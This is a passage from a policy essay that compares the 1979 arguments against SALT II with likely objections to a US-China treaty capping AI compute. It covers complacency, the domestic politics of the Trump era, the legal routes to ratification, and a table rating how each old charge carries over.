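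They also exclude consumer graphics chips, but warn that new methods may let developers train models on them. These chips could become a compute deal's equivalent of the Backfire bomber, a weaker system that SALT II left out of its limits.

### False security

Nitze's warning that Congress would stop paying for weapons would not apply in the same way to AI, because companies pay for most American compute and Congress does not have to approve their budgets.

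A more plausible version is that a deal capping compute might leave the United States needing longer to restart after a breakout. Companies would have little reason to keep building data centres or to employ people who could quickly resume forbidden research. In Gan's baseline, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. China would face the same problem, but a government that directs its companies could more easily pay them to stay ready.

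Dodge and Hochberg come close to this argument when they recall that the democracies failed to rearm while Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. But by their own account, the democracies knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so the treaty had not given them a false sense of security.

A deal could also make governments complacent about the dangers of AI itself, if they treated a pause as a solution and did little with the time. Gan proposes making safety research one of the verified terms. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader, the baseline agreement would last until about month 25 instead of month 19, because both countries would have more to lose by ending it.

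### The politics of falling behind

In March 2019 a group of mostly conservative activists and former officials founded the Committee on the Present Danger: China. Brian Kennedy became its chairman, and its vice-chairman was Frank Gaffney, who had worked in Reagan's Pentagon. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also took part. The committee compared Communist China with the Soviet Union and called for a national effort against China like the earlier one against the Soviets.

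The new committee used the same name but lacked the prominent Democrats who had made the old one effective. A group associated with Bannon was unlikely to win over centrist senators. Dodge and Hochberg's paper, which did not come from the new committee, is closer to what Nitze's committee used to publish.

A more important difference is that the president himself has been arguing against giving up ground. In May 2026 Trump put off signing an order that would have asked developers to submit their models for voluntary review, because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (The Star, *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*, 2026). In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Later that month, after a summit with Xi Jinping, he rejected cooperation on the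 technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Nitze warned that the United States was falling behind and Trump says it is far ahead, but both concluded that an agreement would help the other side. The argument is therefore hard to rebut with figures, because people can want to protect a large American lead or fear losing a small one.

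But Trump has not ruled out every agreement with China, though none of the steps the two governments have taken limits compute. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 26 September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. In November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Days later the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions by AI, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

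The American right is also divided. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article on the America First Policy Institute's website, praised Trump for discussing guardrails with Xi and suggested that he might win a Nobel Peace Prize. If Trump did back a deal, his reputation for toughness towards China would help him win support for it, an advantage Carter lacked with SALT II.

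The central bargain also has opponents outside the political right. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned against any deal that eased American export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. It recalled that at the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. An equal-compute deal would give China far more than it sought in Geneva.

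In Congress, the fear of falling behind competes with fear of the technology. Some members agreed with the company leaders in September that development should slow down, while Trump compared the warnings to a hoax. Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. Until a deal exists, no one can count the votes for it the way Cranston did for SALT II, and general support for caution may prove as unreliable as the early polls on arms control.

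### Treaty, statute or executive agreement

A compute deal would need 67 votes in the Senate only if the president submitted it as a treaty. He could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve it by ordinary legislation, or make an executive agreement on his own authority.

Nixon used the second route for part of SALT I. He submitted the ABM Treaty to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds vote, but asked both houses to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which needed only a majority in each. Under the Senate's usual rules, ending debate on most legislation now takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could block a compute deal submitted this way, compared with 34 for a treaty.

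An executive agreement would avoid both hurdles but would be legally weaker. A 1961 law forbids the president to commit the United States to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with Congress's approval. It is unclear whether data centres count as armaments. Most serve ordinary customers, but the main reason for a deal would be that AI could bring military power.

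Trump could avoid that law by making a political commitment that was not legally binding, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. But the next president could abandon such a commitment, as Trump did when he left the Iran agreement in 2018. China would have reason to hesitate before admitting inspectors in exchange for a promise that might last only until the next election.

The president would also need power over American companies. In 1979 the government owned the missiles that SALT II limited, so Carter could keep to the limits without a vote, but private companies own most AI chips. The president could probably exchange information with China and set up a hotline on his own. Capping training runs or letting foreign inspectors into private data centres would almost certainly require a new law. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress had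 to pass a separate law before international inspectors could enter private chemical plants.

A president could therefore start with an executive agreement on talks and notifications, but a real limit on compute would have to go through Congress, where opponents would get a hearing.

### The charges of 1979 applied to compute

The table rates each charge against a deal that gave both countries the same compute limit.

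| Charge against SALT II | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union was ahead, or soon would be | Fails | The United States has about six times as much compute, so critics object to giving up a lead |
| Equal numbers hid an advantage in heavy missiles | Transfers in altered form | Negotiators can adjust for better chips, but equal national totals could still leave China with the larger leading project |
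| The treaty left out weapons such as the Backfire | Transfers | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and consumer graphics chips raise the same problem |
| A window of vulnerability would open | Transfers in altered form | The danger is a secret lead instead of a missile strike, and equal compute would leave less time to respond |
| Superiority would allow coercion | Transfers in altered form | Nuclear submarines still protect a country that falls behind, but AI has no clear counterpart to them |
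| The other side would cheat without detection | Transfers | Hidden chips could quickly break a low limit on training runs, though they would matter much less to a national total |
| Congress would relax and stop paying for weapons | Fails | Companies pay for most compute, although a long pause could leave them slow to restart |
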